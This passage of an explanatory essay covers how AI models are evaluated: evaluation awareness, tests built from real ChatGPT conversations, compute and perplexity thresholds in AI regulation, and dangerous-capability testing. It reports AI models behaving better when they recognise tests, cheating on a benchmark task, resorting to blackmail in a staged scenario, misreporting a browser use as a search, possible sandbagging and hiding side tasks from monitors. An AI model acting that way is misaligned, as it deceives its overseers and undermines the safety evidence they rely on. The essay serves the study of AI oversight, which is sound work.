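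Developers also watch for models that mention unprompted that they may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often this happens in safety tests and in real use, but warns that silence is no evidence that a model is unaware. Figures from the UK AI Security Institute support this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when the institute asked it afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models, so someone who counted only those would have concluded that awareness was falling.

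*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones well above chance. Telling models that they are talking to real users does not help much, since *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that they still judged the conversation to be a test in 15 to 55% of cases. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that test awareness is a collection of partly related phenomena, which would explain why it can't be measured with a single number.

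Anthropic said in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. For that rating it also relied on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

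Anthropic's technical report on the release gives a more specific figure. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal activity scored the records of its safety audits. In 43% of the records, they linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a reader cannot use the 43% figure to correct the audit results for test awareness.

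A few experiments measure the effect. In a forum post, peralice compared runs of a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Only the sentence differed, so it very probably caused the drop, but this was a few days' work on one task and the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

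Anthropic weakened the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appeared when a situation looked staged. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misbehaviour then became more common in some tests, but that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained only part of the model's improvement. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes a related experiment on the same model, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The model had never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario, but it did in some runs after the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake" and "invented". Suppressing them may also have disturbed other parts of the model's processing, so this experiment is weaker evidence than one that only changes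 a sentence in the instructions.

How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the claim the test is used to support. Suppose the claim is that a model is safe, and that a safe model always passes the test while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time if it takes the situation to be real. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by five. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.1, so it provides almost no evidence of safety.

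A high score on a test of ability is much more reliable, because recognising a mathematics test doesn't enable a model to solve problems that are beyond it, unless it can find the answers somewhere. A low score is less reassuring, especially on tests of dangerous skills. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Failing a safety test isn't conclusive either, since a model that recognises a simulation may misbehave because it expects no real consequences, but the failure still gives the developer something to investigate.

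### Tests built from real conversations

Keeping the questions private doesn't solve this problem, because a system can still recognise that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own sessions into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from every kind of conventional test as tests, whether the questions were public or private, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of their format.

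The OpenAI researchers therefore built tests out of real ChatGPT conversations. They took a conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies contained various kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what the model had done. That rate was the prediction for the new model after release, and the same grader later measured the real rate. The work covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. The new model's sessions looked much more like real use, and the rate at which they showed signs of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

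When the real rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual method relies on prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For those categories it was right 54% of the time, and the new method 92%. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results and also compared the sizes of the errors. These are the numbers of categories in which the new method came closer:

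| Compared with | All categories | Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Real rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that had caused trouble before | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Assuming that nothing would change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, so predictions that assumed no change were hard to beat. On the main measure, the new method did no better than they did overall. It did best in categories where rates had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning, but the developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

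The method's worst error was an underestimate, which is the dangerous kind. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since changed the software, but they will need later releases to test whether that was enough.

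Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Ranking two models by these predictions put the better-behaved one first 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could learn something from such a ranking but shouldn't reject a model because of it.

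Real conversations are a poor place to look for rare, serious failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To find them, developers have to stage situations in which a model might cause serious harm, and test awareness is a bigger problem there. In such tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

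## Single measures as thresholds in AI rules

Staging dangerous situations to test a model takes time and skilled people, so developers and regulators can't do it for every AI model. They look for a quicker measure to decide which models need close attention. Lawmakers have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Developers also treat a low score on a test of dangerous abilities as a sign that a model is safe.

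### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

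That is just over the threshold in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or learning that it will. It can also try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers who fail to comply.

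California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and gives developers no way to rebut the classification. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

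The best argument for using compute is that a developer knows the figure before the model exists. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, ten thousand chips need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to perform 10²⁶, so a developer is unlikely to cross either threshold without planning to. An inspector can easily check the total from the number of chips and the length of the run, and a building full of chips is hard to hide. A benchmark score is available only after training, and two laboratories may measure it differently.

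The argument against using compute as a threshold is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months, and a fixed threshold will miss models that it was designed to cover.

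Developers have also changed how they use computation. Most of it once went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. Both laws count the operations in this stage, but the total doesn't show how a developer divided them between the two stages. Neither law counts the computation a model performs when someone uses it. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, letting a model use 100 times as much computation to answer has typically raised its accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, with no change in its training compute.

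California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has already become a less reliable way to identify frontier AI models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI.

Under the EU's rules, crossing the compute threshold mostly triggers closer examination, and its errors can be corrected in both directions. A provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ floating-point operations is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. Compute is good enough for this role because it only has to pick out most of the models worth examining, though the Commission has to notice the others itself.

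SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of what they can do. Justifying this threshold would require showing that models below it are not among the most capable, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that some are. Missing those models does limited damage, because a company with even one model above the threshold still has duties. But those duties are mainly to publish and report, so wrongly including a model does little harm. By the earlier rule for choosing a cut-off, the threshold should be lower.

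### Perplexity

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The employee prefers it because a measure of what training achieved would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses.

Suppose a model reads "The jury found him guilty" one word at a time. Before each word after the first, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. It gives "jury" and "found" each a probability of 1/8, and "him" and "guilty" each 1/2. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability it gave to the right word, using the geometric mean:

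$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/4} = 4$$

The model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave "jury" and "found" a probability of 1/4 each would have a perplexity of about 2.8. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the second.

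On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen to about 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the average probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

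Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. An example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal left open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it.

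The proposal has some empirical support. Among older models, perplexity predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size. Perplexity also falls with better training methods, just as it does with more computing power. Pachocki thinks this will matter soon, because AI could produce rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027.

But the evidence that particular abilities arrive at particular values comes from one company's models, and almost everything about those models improved over time. thezvi raises this objection to the mathematics example, noting that the breakthroughs came after perplexity fell but that many other things had changed too. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. That makes it hard to justify setting a limit at 0.70 rather than at 0.72 or 0.65.

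Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool. As the basis for a limit, however, Kaplan thinks it has three drawbacks, beginning with its blindness to reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. The last column is a general ability score from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

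| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was much more capable. A regulator using compute might have made the same mistake, since Oxford AIGI puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times that of earlier models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their ability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

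Kaplan also warns that developers could easily game a limit on loss. Developers normally want a model to look better on a test than it is, but under this limit they would want it to look worse, like a defendant whose life depends on a low IQ score. They could change their training to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, at almost no cost. For example, a developer could hold back some computer code and train the model on it only after the measurement. Pachocki concedes that progress in training methods can blur the boundary between stages, so an inspector might struggle to show that this was cheating.

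Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This is a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, but a weak objection to a limit that also covers later training.

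The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed perplexity's failure to reflect advances outside pretraining as a weakness, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors work inside the companies. How the measures are combined matters more than whether perplexity is one of them. If crossing *any* limit stopped development, GPT-4.5 would trigger the perplexity limit, o3 would trigger the ability limit, and a developer who gamed perplexity would still face the other limits. If development stopped only when a developer crossed *all* of them, gaming perplexity would be enough to avoid a stop.

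Comparing companies is harder still, because their models don't all divide text into the same tokens. Suppose the first model in the example splits "guilty" into two tokens, "guil" and "ty", and gives "ty" a probability of 1 after "guil". It predicts the sentence as well as before, but the average now covers five tokens instead of four, so its log-perplexity falls from 1.39 to 1.11. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies may need to divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. They would also need a shared test text that nobody trains on.

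It also isn't clear which property of a model the limit is meant to track. More capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Kaplan accepts, so a model with a lower loss may well be harder to monitor, but it need not behave worse. IT之家 lists Anthropic's automated misalignment scores for four recent models, where a lower score is better. From the smallest pretrained model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may be better at recognising the tests, so these scores don't show that scale makes models safer.

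A perplexity limit would not only trigger an examination but also stop development until the developer passed it. A mistaken stop could set a company back by months. Justifying such a limit would require evidence from several companies that models on either side of it differ in how well people can monitor them, and so far the published evidence is mostly about what models can do. A sharp fall in loss is already a good enough reason for a developer to examine its next model closely, but an unchanged loss is no reason to skip the examination. thezvi points out that OpenAI's figure hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable.

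### Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities

Compute and perplexity are only indirect measures of the harm that regulators worry about. A dangerous-capability test is more direct because it checks whether a model can do something that would help it or its user cause great harm, such as breaking into a computer network or evading a monitor. If the model fails, its developer may conclude that it is safe. This conclusion holds only if the tested tasks are necessary steps towards the harm, the model showed its full ability in the test, and the result remains valid until the next test.

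Suppose a developer worries that a model will secretly sabotage its research, and finds that the model can't get faulty code past a monitor. This result is reassuring only if all sabotage has to pass that monitor. A model might switch the monitor off, or work on a machine that has none. The developer therefore needs a map of the routes to the harm, and evidence from people who have tried hard to find others. Records of real incidents also help, because one incident that bypassed the tested step would show that the step isn't necessary. If every route includes an easy step, that step makes a better test than a hard one, because a model that can't do it can't finish any of the routes. A model that fails a very hard task may still have plenty of other ways to do damage.

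Testing a model at full strength means giving it the tools, instructions, time and number of attempts that someone determined to misuse it would provide. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single one, but in 60 independent attempts it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Testers should show that the score has stopped rising as they add effort, and that the model was not refusing or holding back.

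Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show how difficult this can be. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes one that measured whether the model could take harmful actions at well-chosen moments. Anthropic didn't trust the result because its efforts to bring out the ability were too weak, and it had no alternative test. In another test, the model had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at keeping the task out of its visible reasoning but scored worse in the other two conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were real, but thezvi complains that it didn't explain why it was confident. The company also had an AI model check 1,000 test records for signs of refusal or deliberate failure. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't detect deliberate failure that leaves no signs.

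A test result has to hold until the next test, but it can stop holding even if the tested model doesn't change. Users may find better ways to work with the model, and the developer will soon have a new one. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months. Tests can also be too imprecise to show how far a model is from a threshold. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The range is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit.

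Suppose, for illustration, that some harm requires the ability to complete 40-hour tasks, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. Suppose also that the best estimate for a developer's current model is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. If the best estimate is right, the developer has about seven months before its models reach 40 hours. If the true figure is 5 hours, it has a year. If the true figure is 66 hours, the model passed 40 hours before anyone tested it. Testing every six months would be frequent enough for the best estimate, but not for the top of the range.

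Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on all three premises to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The company claims that it has considered enough routes to harm and that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists as limitations that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that abilities may change suddenly with scale. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

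METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's own review.

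The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain why people can agree about the risk without agreeing about misalignment. The company calls severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training it actually used, and its tests of how the models behave. Each of these four grounds alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the four were independent and each multiplied the odds against such misalignment by three, together they would multiply those odds by 81. But a model that hides its goals whenever it recognises a test could undermine several grounds at once, just as poor English can lower a person's score on every IQ test. The combined evidence might then be little better than the strongest single ground.

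Low scores provide most of the evidence that models are safe, and they will stop providing it once models become capable enough. A developer can treat a low score as sufficient evidence for one model, under specified conditions, until a stated date. It should set that date according to how far the model is below the threshold, allowing for the test's error. A high score should trigger closer examination, because a model that can do harm may still have good safeguards or no inclination to do it. If a developer relies mainly on low scores as evidence of safety, it needs to have better evidence about misalignment ready before the scores rise.

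Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. Its February risk report concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic updated the threshold in its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to internal data, then agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found that those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already, sooner than Anthropic expected. METR published this finding in November, almost four months later.
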